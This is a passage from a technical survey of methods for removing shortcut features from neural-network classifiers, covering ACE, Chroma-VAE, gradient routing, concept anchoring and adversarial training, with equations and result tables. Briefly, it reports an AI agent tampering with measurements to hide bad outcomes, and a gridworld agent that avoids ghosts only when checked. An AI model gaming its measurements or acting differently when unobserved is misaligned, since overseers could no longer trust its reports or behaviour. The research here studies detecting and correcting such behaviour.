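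Colour and shape occupy the same pixels in the coloured digits, so no limit on area can separate them. The method also looks poorly suited to the X-rays of Zech and colleagues, where most image regions were each enough to identify the hospital. Müller and colleagues tried the method on chest X-rays of COVID-19 and pneumonia. Heat maps showed the classifier's focus moving from text in the corners towards the lungs, but they had no shortcut-free test set to check whether accuracy improved.

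### Roadblocks

Niu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Roadblocks for Temporarily Disabling Shortcuts and Learning New Knowledge*, use a classifier that has already learned the shortcut. They freeze this "blocked model" $B$ and train an autoencoder $A$ to edit images so that $B$ cannot classify them. A new classifier, the "explorer" $C$, learns from the edited images. The autoencoder and the explorer take turns to train:

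$$\min_A \; \lambda_{\text{rb}} \lVert B(A(x)) - u \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{rec}} \lVert A(x) - x \rVert^2, \qquad \min_C \; \lVert C(A(x)) - y \rVert^2 .$$

Here $y$ is the correct label written as a vector, and $u = (1/n, \dots, 1/n)$ gives each of the $n$ classes equal probability. The autoencoder is trained to bring $B$'s output close to $u$, because a confident wrong prediction could still reveal the class.

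The explorer's loss does not train the autoencoder. If the blocked model uses only colour, changing other features does not help to block it, and the reconstruction term penalises every change, so shape is preserved. A reconstruction term that is too weak may leave the edited images too damaged to learn from, while one that is too strong leaves the colour in place for the explorer to learn again. If the blocked model uses the core feature, training pushes the autoencoder to remove that feature too.

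Freezing the blocked model avoids the lens's problem of continually adapting to a classifier that switches to using shape. But the autoencoder then only has to confuse one fixed network. It could recolor all red digits in a shade that confuses $B$, and the explorer could then learn the new shade as its shortcut.

In practice the explorers learned much more about shape. On digits in ten colours, where 0.5% of examples conflicted with the shortcut, accuracy on test images with unrelated colours rose from 35.2% to 66.6%. ReBias, an earlier method that uses prior knowledge of the shortcut, reached 70.5%. Niu and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect heavy makeup in CelebA portraits, with gender as the shortcut. Accuracy on portraits that conflict with the shortcut rose from 33.8% to 64.1%. Editing visibly changed the colours of the digits, but in the portraits it mostly caused blurring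 around the outline of the face.

Each explorer can join the set of blocked models, and training can continue until no new explorer fits the data. This produces several classifiers but doesn't determine which one to keep. Niu and colleagues advise against discarding any feature automatically, because an easy feature may be a good one. They suggest combining the classifiers or, when the aim is to remove a shortcut, keeping the one that fits the training data best. That rule works in their experiments because the core feature always matches the label. On the noisier digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, the same rule would keep the classifier that relies on colour, which is the shortcut.

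### Faces captioned HAPPY and SAD

When features are completely correlated, even comparing training accuracy can't identify the shortcut. In the HappyFaces benchmark, from the company Aligned AI, every smiling face in the labelled training set has the word HAPPY written across it, and every unsmiling face has the word SAD. At least four rules fit the training labels perfectly, and the designer might want a classifier that recognises expressions or one that reads captions.

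| Rule for answering "happy" | Smiling, HAPPY | Unsmiling, SAD | Smiling, SAD | Unsmiling, HAPPY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The face smiles | happy | sad | happy | sad |
| The caption is HAPPY | happy | sad | sad | happy |
| Both are true | happy | sad | sad | sad |
| Either is true | happy | sad | happy | happy |

The training set contains only the first two kinds of image, so nothing in the data favours one rule over another. Treating the easiest feature as the shortcut would probably mean removing the caption, since large letters are easy to learn. That is right only if the designer wants the model to use expressions rather than text, and the images and labels are identical in both cases.

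The benchmark therefore requires two classifiers, one for expressions and one for captions. It provides a second, unlabeled set of images in which some faces and captions conflict. The share of conflicting images is called the mix rate. Only scores above 75% show progress. Two classifiers that both read the caption would average 75% over the four kinds of image, because the one meant to classify expressions would be right half the time.

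### Learning several concepts with ACE

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe a method for this problem, partly funded by Aligned AI. Its name stands for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". Instead of removing a feature, ACE trains a network with two output layers, or heads, that agree on the labelled images and disagree on some of the unlabelled ones. Each training step works as follows:

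1. Train both heads to predict the labels of a batch of labelled images.
2. For each unlabelled image, compute the probability that the first head answers 0 and the second answers 1, which is $p_1(0|x)\,p_2(1|x)$. Do the same for the opposite disagreement.
3. Select the $k$ images with the highest probability of each kind of disagreement.
4. Train the heads to disagree more confidently on those images, and ignore the rest.

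The loss on the unlabelled images is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}} \big[-\log p_1(0|x) - \log p_2(1|x)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}} \big[-\log p_1(1|x) - \log p_2(0|x)\big],$$

where $T_{01}$ and $T_{10}$ are the two sets of selected images. The user sets $k$ by giving a lower bound on the mix rate. With a bound of 10% and a batch of 64 unlabelled images, $k$ is 3. The bound starts at zero and rises during training, so small initial differences between the heads can grow into different concepts.

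Two earlier methods encourage different amounts of disagreement between heads. DivDis, by Lee and colleagues, minimises the mutual information between the heads' predictions to make them as close to independent as possible. D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), rewards disagreement on every unlabelled image.

Suppose 10% of the unlabelled faces conflict with their captions, half in each direction. A perfect expression classifier and a perfect caption reader then have 0.53 bits of mutual information, so the DivDis loss would be lower for a less accurate but independent pair. D-BAT would penalise the perfect pair for agreeing on the other 90%. The ACE loss is zero for the perfect pair, provided the bound is no higher than the true rate in each direction.

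The loss also excludes one misleading pair of rules, "both are true" and "either is true", because they disagree in only one direction. For imbalanced datasets, however, Daniels and colleagues use a variant that pools disagreements in both directions and selects the most likely ones, so the misleading pair could also reach zero loss.

In tests on six datasets with complete correlation, at mix rates from 10% to 100%, ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at 10%. ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best at 50% and above but poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) also found that DivDis and D-BAT are highly sensitive to the data distribution.

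They also used the original Waterbirds, where 5% of the training images conflict with the shortcut.

| Method | Bird, average accuracy | Background, average accuracy | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

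ACE's clearest advantage is that its second head learns the background much better. Its lead over DivDis in the worst group is within the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues reported 81.0% to 85.6% for DivDis on this dataset after tuning it on labelled images from the test conditions, so tuning may matter more than the choice of loss. The bound of 0.5 happens to equal the true mix rate, and results were far worse with the smaller bound.

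Users who do not know the mix rate can try several bounds and keep the highest one that does not noticeably raise the loss on held-out data. Daniels and colleagues call their threshold for a noticeable rise ad hoc, and they chose it using test results. They also warn that the heads may disagree about something irrelevant while still fitting all the labels.

### Choosing between the concepts

In the mix-rate experiments, Daniels and colleagues used test labels to decide which head represented which concept. The results therefore show whether the wanted concept is among the candidates. Choosing it is a separate step that needs new information.

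The most direct way to decide which feature is the shortcut is to label a few examples from the conditions of use. Lee and colleagues label the images on which the heads disagree most and keep the head that is right more often. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% with 16 such labels. Choosing between the two networks in an ordinary ensemble in the same way gave only 36.0%, because neither network had learned to recognise the birds. In a simpler task that paired digits with photographs of cars and trucks, one label was enough.

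The labels must come from conditions like those at test time, because a few extra labels from the training conditions would tend to select the colour head. In Yang and colleagues' version of the two-colour digits, when colour and shape disagree, colour is right for 75% of the training images and shape is right for 96% of the images in the reversed test.

A person can also choose without labelling anything, by looking at heat maps of what each head uses. This worked for the paired digits and photographs, which sit in separate parts of the image, but it would not help with colour and shape, which occupy the same pixels.

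*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) used a single human choice to select between two goals in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. In new levels with the coin in random places, an ordinary agent collected it 59.1% of the time, little better than the 55.5% for always moving right. An earlier version of ACE produced both goals as candidates, and a person could pick the right one by comparing two images. The resulting agent collected the coin 71.7% of the time. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, with no human choice, collected it 65.4% of the time.

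Sometimes knowledge of the task is enough to identify the shortcut. Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to detecting when an AI agent has tampered with measurements to hide a bad outcome. In their data, tampering only ever makes a bad outcome look good, so when the two heads disagree, the wanted head must be the one that predicts "bad".

The rejected head can also be useful because its predictions estimate the shortcut's value for each unlabelled image, and many removal methods need those values. On Waterbirds, even the best ACE background head would get about 9% of them wrong.

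## Giving the shortcut its own part of the code

Chroma-VAE, the method of Yang and colleagues, doesn't need labels for the shortcut. It assumes that a classifier learns the shortcut first, and uses one classifier to draw the shortcut into a small part of the code so that a second classifier can learn from the rest. With gradient routing and Sparse Concept Anchoring, the researcher instead chooses before training where in the code a feature will go, which requires labels for at least a few examples.

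### How Chroma-VAE works

Chroma-VAE grew out of an experiment on CelebA portraits. Yang and colleagues pasted a small blue patch onto 90% of the portraits of blond people and trained a classifier to recognise blond hair. They then froze the classifier and trained a decoder to redraw the portraits from one of the classifier's hidden layers. The decoder reproduced the patch sharply but drew the faces badly, and it gave nearly the same face to every portrait with a patch. The hidden layer had kept the information about the patch and lost most of the rest. Heat maps showed that the classifier relied more on the patch when the layer was smaller. With 4 units it used almost nothing else, while with 128 it also used other regions of the image.

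A classifier with limited capacity therefore tends to keep the shortcut and drop everything else. Chroma-VAE splits a VAE's code into $z = (z_1, z_2)$ and attaches such a classifier to $z_1$, which should end up with the shortcut, while $z_2$ should hold everything else.

1. Train the encoder, the decoder and a first classifier $C_1$ together. The decoder receives both parts of the code, and $C_1$ receives only $z_1$.
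2. Discard $C_1$ and freeze the encoder.
3. Train a second classifier on $z_2$ alone, with the same labels. This is the classifier to use.

The loss in the first step adds a classification term to the ordinary VAE loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}(x) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\; C_1(\mu_1(x))\big).$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, $\mu_1(x)$ is the encoder's mean for $z_1$, and $\lambda$ compensates for the much larger size of the reconstruction term.

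This loss discourages colour in $z_2$ only indirectly. The classification term puts colour into $z_1$, where the decoder can also use it, so a second copy in $z_2$ would increase the KL penalty and barely improve the reconstruction. The decoder also needs the digit's shape, which has to go into $z_2$ if $z_1$ has no room for it.

Yang and colleagues checked the split by replacing one part of the code with random noise and decoding the result. When they kept $z_1$ and randomised $z_2$, they got many different faces, all with the patch if the original had one. When they kept $z_2$ instead, they got faces close to the original, some with a patch and some without. On the coloured digits, keeping $z_1$ preserved the colour and keeping $z_2$ preserved the digit.

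### Why the first part has to be small

If $z_1$ is too large, it also encodes the core feature, which leaves little in $z_2$ for the second classifier to use. This is a risk with the coloured digits, because storing shape in $z_1$ can slightly lower the first classifier's loss. A classifier that uses only colour has an expected loss of at least 0.469 bits per image. Using shape as well lowers this minimum to 0.399 bits.

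When the correlation is complete and the labels are clean, colour alone brings the loss to zero, so this reward disappears. That fits Yang and colleagues' claim that their method works better as the shortcut becomes more reliable, whereas most methods work worse.

For the digits, they used a code with 32 coordinates, 8 of them in $z_1$. They suggest first making the whole code large enough for good reconstructions, then choosing the size of $z_1$ by looking at the partly randomised images. Someone who knows what the shortcut looks like can choose the size this way without shortcut labels. Raising the KL weight $\beta$ above 1 made the results worse.

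### Results

| Classifier on coloured digits | Training conditions | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.8% | 17.8% |
| VAE and classifier trained together, code not split | 89.0% | 13.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Network given greyscale digits | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| Chroma-VAE, first classifier ($z_1$) | 89.0% | 14.5% |
| Chroma-VAE, second classifier ($z_2$) | 72.5% | 72.4% |

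Just Train Twice, an earlier method, trains a network briefly, then trains again with more weight on the images the network got wrong. Chroma-VAE beats it easily and comes close to the 75% limit for a classifier that uses only shape. It also beats the network trained without colour, which should have been hard to beat. That network was probably fitting the noise in the labels, since Arjovsky and colleagues got about 73% accuracy with greyscale digits.

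The 72.4% comes from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the codes of all the training images and gives each new image the most common label among the codes nearest its own. It did better than a small neural network on the same codes. This may be because averaging over many neighbours reduces the effect of noisy labels, but there may be a less welcome reason.

The larger tests used photographs and X-rays. The shortcut and the label were completely correlated in training for the first three rows of the next table. Each clothing image shows a digit, which is the shortcut, beside a coat or a dress. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

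| Task (shortcut) | Ordinary network | Just Train Twice | Chroma-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair (gender) | 64.2% / 29.4% | 65.3% / 28.3% | 82.0% / 54.4% |
| CelebA, attractive (smiling) | 62.5% / 21.5% | 64.7% / 30.0% | 66.9% / 53.1% |
| Clothing (digit) | 50.4% / 0.6% | 50.6% / 0.8% | 78.5% / 73.8% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia (source of image) | 85.0% / 10.3% | 64.2% / 52.3% | 59.9% / 57.8% |

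Just Train Twice relies on training images that contradict the shortcut, and under complete correlation there are none. Chroma-VAE does not need such images, and its gains in the first three rows are large.

The X-ray result is much weaker than it looks from worst-group accuracy alone. Yang and colleagues mixed X-rays from two collections so that 10% of the X-rays from one collection showed pneumonia, compared with 90% from the other. Average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%, partly because the classifier gave up the shortcut. The shortcut must also help on the test set, since with four groups of equal size, a network that scored 10.3% on one of them could average at most 77.6%, less than the 85.0% reported. But guessing at random would score about 50% on every group, so a classifier that averages 59.9% has learned little about pneumonia. Yang and colleagues blame the VAE, which models X-rays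 too poorly to capture the signs of disease.

### A shortcut that is shrunk but still there

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) argue in *Shortcut Invariance* that Chroma-VAE's success depends on the nearest-neighbour classifier. When they replaced it with logistic regression or a small neural network, most of the robustness disappeared. They attribute this to the shortcut remaining in $z_2$ at a reduced scale. A coordinate that varies very little has little effect on the distances a nearest-neighbour classifier compares, but a linear or neural classifier can give that coordinate a large weight.

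For example, a code could describe each of 1,000 coloured digits with two coordinates. The first describes shape and is spread evenly between −1 and 1, with the digits 5–9 above zero. The second is positive for red digits and negative for green ones. The classifiers have to label a green 7 whose shape coordinate is 0.5. The nearest-neighbour classifier uses the 32 closest training images.

| | Colour coordinate is ±1 | Colour coordinate is ±0.001 |
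|---|---|---|
| The 32 nearest neighbours | all green 5–9s | 5–9s, about 70% of them red |
| Neighbours with label 1 | about 8 | about 24 |
| Nearest-neighbour prediction | 0, following colour | 1, following shape |
| Weight that a linear classifier gives colour | $w$ | $1000w$ |
| Linear prediction | 0, following colour | 0, following colour |

Shrinking the coordinate changes which digits count as close but removes no information, and the linear classifier makes exactly the same predictions in both columns. One simple check is to rescale every coordinate of $z_2$ to the same variance before looking for neighbours, which in this example would restore colour to ±1.

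A real code needs far less shrinkage to hide the colour. If the other 23 coordinates of $z_2$ each have a variance of 1, the squared distance between two random images is about 46, and a colour coordinate of ±0.1 adds at most 0.04. The VAE's loss does little to remove a copy this faint, because a coordinate whose mean is $\pm\delta$ adds only $\delta^2/2$ to the KL term, or 0.005 when $\delta = 0.1$. The decoder can hardly use the copy, because the encoder adds much larger noise during training. But the second classifier receives the means without the noise, so it can read the colour perfectly.

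Pal and colleagues give no accuracies for their comparison of classifiers, and they were promoting a competing method, which keeps the whole code and trains the classifier to be insensitive to the shortcut. But the original results suggest the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues reversed the colour of every training digit and measured how far each coordinate moved. The coordinates of $z_2$ moved less than those of $z_1$. Because the pressure in the loss is indirect, one would expect it to make $z_2$ less sensitive to colour, but not completely insensitive.

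Pal and colleagues tested Chroma-VAE on two more datasets. On one of them, Waterbirds with complete correlation, its worst-group accuracy was 11.2%, below the 23.9% of an ordinary network. Its average accuracy was 70.5%, below the 77.8% from labelling every bird a landbird. Yang and colleagues had warned that a background might hold too much information for their method, which is designed to find a shortcut that takes up little room.

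The second dataset was Camelyon17, in which the task is to find tumours in microscope images of tissue and the shortcut is each hospital's way of staining and scanning its slides. Chroma-VAE scored 74.5% on hospitals not in the training data, compared with 81.6% for an ordinary network. The main problem here seems to be a loss of useful detail, since Chroma-VAE was already 13 points behind on the training hospitals, at 82.6%. Its score fell by 8 points on the new hospitals, less than the ordinary network's 14-point drop.

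### Do generative models avoid shortcuts?

Yang and colleagues concluded that generative training does not prevent shortcut learning without splitting the code, even though a model that has to reproduce the whole image cannot ignore the digit's shape. In the second row of their digit results, a VAE trained together with a classifier scored 13.2% on the reversed test, worse than an ordinary network. Yet Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) report success in avoiding shortcuts with generative classifiers in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*.

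Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "generative classifier". The VAE in that row is a hybrid, which learns a model of the images, $p(x)$, and a separate predictor of the label, $p(y|x)$, from the same code. Reconstruction puts shape into the code, but the predictor is free to ignore it. Li and colleagues train a model of the images in each class, $p(x|y)$, and choose the label that makes the image most probable:

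$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \; p(x|y)\,p(y).$$

For images, the method uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. To classify an image, it adds noise, has the model remove the noise once for each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest error. For text, it puts each possible label in front of the passage and compares how well a language model predicts the passage.

The two papers agree about hybrids, which learn both to predict the label and to model the text. Li and colleagues trained the same network in three ways on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when the network learned only to predict the label from the text, 35.4% when it also learned to model the text, and 61.4% when it learned to model the text given the label.

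The next table compares Li and colleagues' classifiers with ordinary training and with the best of four discriminative methods, one of which is ordinary training. They trained every model from scratch, so the ordinary network does worse on Waterbirds than it did in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary network | Best discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
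| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images, worst region in later years | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The gains on Waterbirds and Camelyon17 are impressive, particularly because Chroma-VAE did badly on both. The advantage on CelebA is negligible. The method is also slow because the diffusion model has to run many times for each label, and Li and colleagues say this takes an impractical amount of computation.

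Modelling $p(x|y)$ does not reliably prevent shortcut learning either. Yang and colleagues tried a VAE of this kind on the portraits with blue patches, and it did as badly as the hybrids. When they moved the patch to the people who were not blond, the VAE's accuracy was 4.0%, compared with 87.2% for Chroma-VAE. Even a perfect model of the training images would classify anyone with the patch as blond, because in training the patch appeared only on blond people.

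The same reasoning applies to the coloured digits. By Bayes' rule, an exact model of $p(x|y)$ gives the exact $p(y|x)$ of the training data, which favours the label that matches the colour, so a perfect generative classifier would score 10% on the reversed test.

Generative classifiers can help when the core feature is more reliable than the shortcut. Li and colleagues show this with artificial data in which the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature is normally distributed around $y$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the shortcut equals $yB$ with probability 0.9 and $-yB$ otherwise. The other 1,024 features are noise. They compare logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a simple generative classifier that fits a normal distribution to each class.

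With unlimited data, LDA weights each feature by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. If $B = 1$, the shortcut gets a weight of $1.6/0.36 = 4.4$. The core feature gets $2/\sigma^2$, which is 89 when $\sigma = 0.15$, so the shortcut hardly matters. When $\sigma = 0.6$, the core feature's weight is only 5.6, and LDA correctly classifies 63% of the shortcut-conflicting examples, compared with 95% using the core feature alone.

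The experiments by Li and colleagues match this pattern. At $\sigma = 0.15$, LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. At $\sigma = 0.6$, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shortcut-conflicting data. In Waterbirds, the bird predicts the label more reliably than the background does, which favours a generative classifier, but in the coloured digits the shortcut is the more reliable feature.

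### Gradient routing

Chroma-VAE leaves it to the first classifier to decide what goes into $z_1$. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the designer decide, by controlling which training examples can change which parts of a network. For each example the designer supplies a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, and the network replaces the code $z$ by

$$m \odot z + (1 - m) \odot \mathrm{sg}(z).$$

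The stop-gradient operation $\mathrm{sg}$ leaves a value unchanged but blocks the training signal through it. The formula therefore returns $z$, so the decoder receives the full code, but the example trains the encoder only through the coordinates where the mask is 1.

In their first experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder on greyscale digits with a code of 32 coordinates. They used the digits 0–4 to train only the top half of the code and the digits 5–9 to train only the bottom half. To see what each half contained, they trained an extra decoder on each half without letting it change the code. The next table gives the average error per pixel for the decoder trained on the bottom half.

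| Training of the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, with penalties on the code | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, no penalties, a separate main decoder for each set | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No routing, with penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Trained on 5–9 only, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With routing and penalties, the bottom half held almost nothing about the digits 0–4, and the extra decoder drew nearly the same blur for all of them. The last row shows why the penalties matter. An encoder that was never trained on the digits 0–4 still produces codes that a decoder can use to redraw them, because the strokes that make up a 5 or a 9 also describe a 3. Routing controls what a part of the code learns from, but it doesn't stop other information from passing through.

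The main penalty is on the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. It discourages faint copies better than the KL term in Chroma-VAE because it penalizes a coordinate of size $\delta$ in proportion to $\delta$ instead of $\delta^2$. A second penalty, on correlations between the halves, helped but was not essential. Cloud and colleagues say that the clean split needed heavy penalties and a specific setup, and that the separation was less distinct with other settings.

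In one respect, these digits are an easier case than a colour shortcut, because each image belongs wholly to one half of the code and so needs only one mask. A red 7 contains both the shortcut (its colour) and the core feature (its shape), and a single mask for the image can't send them to different halves. The designer would need a separate loss for each feature. Chroma-VAE does something similar by letting the classification loss reach the encoder only through $z_1$.

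Gradient routing can work when only some examples have labels, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the labelled examples have created a feature in the chosen place, that feature also helps with similar unlabelled examples, so the network is less likely to learn it again elsewhere.

One test used an agent that moves around a small grid and can finish on a diamond, the intended goal, or on a ghost. The training program distinguished the two only in some episodes, the checked ones, and the agent could see which squares were being checked. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided ghosts when they were checked and went to nearby ghosts when they were not. With routing, checked episodes trained either a diamond module or a ghost module, and unchecked episodes trained the whole network. Using only the diamond module gave reasonable behaviour with 1% of squares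 checked. At 5%, it matched what the other methods achieved with about six times as much checking.

Later work has focused on language models. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, blocked the updates to a network's weights directly, which leaks less information than blocking the signal through its activations. They trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish to a reserved set of weights. When some Spanish stories were unlabelled, deleting those weights removed more Spanish than filtering the labelled ones out of the training data. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to models of up to 32 billion parameters, and deleting the reserved part removed nearly all the unwanted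 behaviour.

### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, fix a feature's place by adding terms to the loss. They rescale every code to length 1, so that codes differ only in direction, and choose a direction $v$ for the feature. For each labelled example of the feature, the loss includes

$$1 - z \cdot v,$$

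which is zero when the code points exactly along $v$. Another term, the average of $(z_i \cdot z_j)^{100}$ over pairs of examples, spreads the codes out. The high power means that it affects only codes that are almost identical: a similarity of 0.99 contributes 0.37, and one of 0.9 contributes 0.00003.

They tested the method on an autoencoder whose inputs were single colours, each given as amounts of red, green and blue. They anchored red to the first coordinate of a code with four or five coordinates. About 83 of the 96,064 training examples had labels, some of them deliberately unreliable.

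To suppress red, they subtract from each code its component along the anchor, $z' = z - (z \cdot v)\,v$. To remove red permanently, they zero the weights into and out of the code's first coordinate. The table shows how much each operation raised the squared reconstruction error, which was close to zero beforehand. For red, an output of middle grey would give an error of 0.25, and a random colour would give 0.33 on average.

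| Colour | Anchor only, suppression | Anchor only, removal | With repulsion, suppression | With repulsion, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, grey | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the anchor alone, permanent removal also destroyed cyan, because the anchor brings red to the first coordinate but doesn't keep other colours off it. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore added terms that push all examples off that coordinate, strongly at the start of training and weakly later, so that red could move into an empty space. With these terms, removal affected red and left cyan intact.

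These results come from the best models from 60 training runs for each design. The fit between the damage and a colour's similarity to red varied more for removal ($R^2 = 0.86 \pm 0.15$) than for suppression ($0.95 \pm 0.02$), so a single run might give a less selective result.

A code can still contain the feature even when the reconstruction error is large. Suppression leaves a code with length $\sqrt{1 - (z \cdot v)^2}$, which is close to 0 for red and exactly 1 for any colour at right angles to the anchor. A decoder trained on codes of length 1 cannot use this difference, but a new probe could identify red from the length alone. Fraser and Wielopolski note a similar risk after permanent removal, where unusually small values inside the encoder might reveal what is missing.

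*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later summary of the work, describes gradient routing as a closely related method that constrains a network's updates, whereas anchoring shapes its activations. It lists transformers, the networks behind language models, as the next thing to try.

The experiment did not test a feature that is correlated with another one, which is the case that matters for shortcut removal. Its training colours were drawn evenly from the whole range, so the examples labelled red had nothing else in common. Among the coloured digits, 70% of the red ones are 5–9s, so an anchor trained on a random sample of them could attract shape as well as colour. Labelling equal numbers of red 0–4s and red 5–9s would reduce that risk, but if the correlation is complete and the labels are clean, there are no red 0–4s to label.

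## Adversaries and dependence penalties for a known shortcut

When every training image is labelled for both the task and the shortcut, training can directly penalise shortcut information in the code, but that information is hard to measure. Some methods train a second network to predict the shortcut from the code, and others use a formula for the statistical dependence between the two. With either measure, training may lower the penalty without removing the shortcut from the code.

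### Gradient reversal

Adversarial training adds a classifier $A$, the adversary, which learns to predict the shortcut $s$ from the code $z$. The encoder $E$ and the task classifier $C$ train against it:

$$\min_{E,\,C}\; \mathrm{CE}(y, C(z)) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(s, A(z)), \qquad \min_A\; \mathrm{CE}(s, A(z)).$$

The encoder and adversary are in a two-player game, because a change to the code that raises the adversary's loss lowers the encoder's. Ganin and Lempitsky's gradient reversal layer (2015), placed between the code and the adversary, allows both networks to be trained in a single pass. It passes the code forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back, so the gradient that improves the adversary's predictions of colour is reversed and pushes the encoder to make colour harder to predict.

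A perfect adversary's loss would equal $H(s|z)$, the uncertainty about the shortcut that remains when the code is known. Raising that loss would lower the mutual information $I(z;s) = H(s) - H(s|z)$, which is zero only when the code and the shortcut are independent. A real adversary has a higher loss than a perfect one, so its loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) points out that the gap between this bound and the true value can be arbitrarily large when the adversary comes from a restricted class, as it always does in practice.

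Even a perfect adversary would enforce full independence, which on the coloured digits would damage the shape information.

### Attributes recovered after adversarial training

The best-known warning about adversaries comes from Elazar and Goldberg's *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment of an emoji they had deleted or whether the tweet mentioned another user, while an adversary learned to predict the race, gender or age of the tweet's author. The task and demographic labels were balanced and unrelated to each other, so chance accuracy was 50% and removing the demographic information did not, in principle, have to reduce accuracy on the main task.

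In the sentiment task, the encoder retained some information about race even though the adversary's accuracy on race fell to 49.0%, about chance. Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It predicted race correctly 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The other tasks gave similar results.

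| Task | Attribute | Recovered after ordinary training | Recovered after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Larger adversaries, heavier weights and groups of adversaries sometimes helped, but none removed the attributes completely. Using five adversaries reduced the recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the task.

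An adversary can fail to predict an attribute that the code still contains, because the encoder keeps changing the code during training. Suppose the adversary has learned that a positive first coordinate means red. If the encoder flips the sign of that coordinate, the adversary gets every colour wrong until it learns the new rule, and then the encoder can flip the sign again. The adversary's accuracy may hover around 50% throughout, even though a classifier trained on the frozen code could predict the colour perfectly.

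Esser, Haux and Ommer (2019), in *Unsupervised Robust Disentangling of Latent Characteristics for Image Synthesis*, found the same failure in an autoencoder whose code had one part for a person's pose and another for appearance. They trained two classifiers to detect dependence between the parts but used only one of them to train the encoder. That classifier soon detected almost no dependence, while the other still detected plenty.

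With the adversary alone, the pose code evidently carried information about appearance, and this leak was visible in the images. A standard score for recognising the same person was 37.4 when the decoder reconstructed a fashion photograph using its own pose code, but 10.5 when the pose code came from a different photograph.

Esser and colleagues' remedy uses the gap between the two classifiers to set the weight of a KL penalty on the pose code. When the gap grows, the weight rises and the code can hold less information of any kind. This raised the two scores to 52.9 and 47.1. A heavy KL penalty alone also prevents leakage, but it removes useful detail and blurs the images.

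There is a second problem when the shortcut and the label are correlated. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that an encoder can keep using the shortcut without giving the adversary any higher accuracy. Their theorem covers linear adversaries with no offset, so the boundary passes through zero. For example, a one-number code for the coloured digits could take these values:

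| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 0–4 | −0.7 | −1.3 |

An adversary given only the sign predicts the colour correctly 70% of the time, the same accuracy as from shape alone, but the four values identify the colour of every digit. The mixture also helps the task classifier, because colour usually matches the label and makes most correct predictions more confident.

Kumar and colleagues measured how much a classifier relied on the shortcut by its accuracy on examples where the shortcut suggests the wrong label, relative to a classifier trained without the correlation between shortcut and label. Adversarial training reduced this reliance somewhat in a task of detecting contradictions between sentences, where negation words were the shortcut. It made no significant difference on two sets of tweets. It also caused a classifier that initially did not use the shortcut to start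 using it.

They also point out that the task classifier may be ignoring an attribute that Elazar and Goldberg's test detects in the code.

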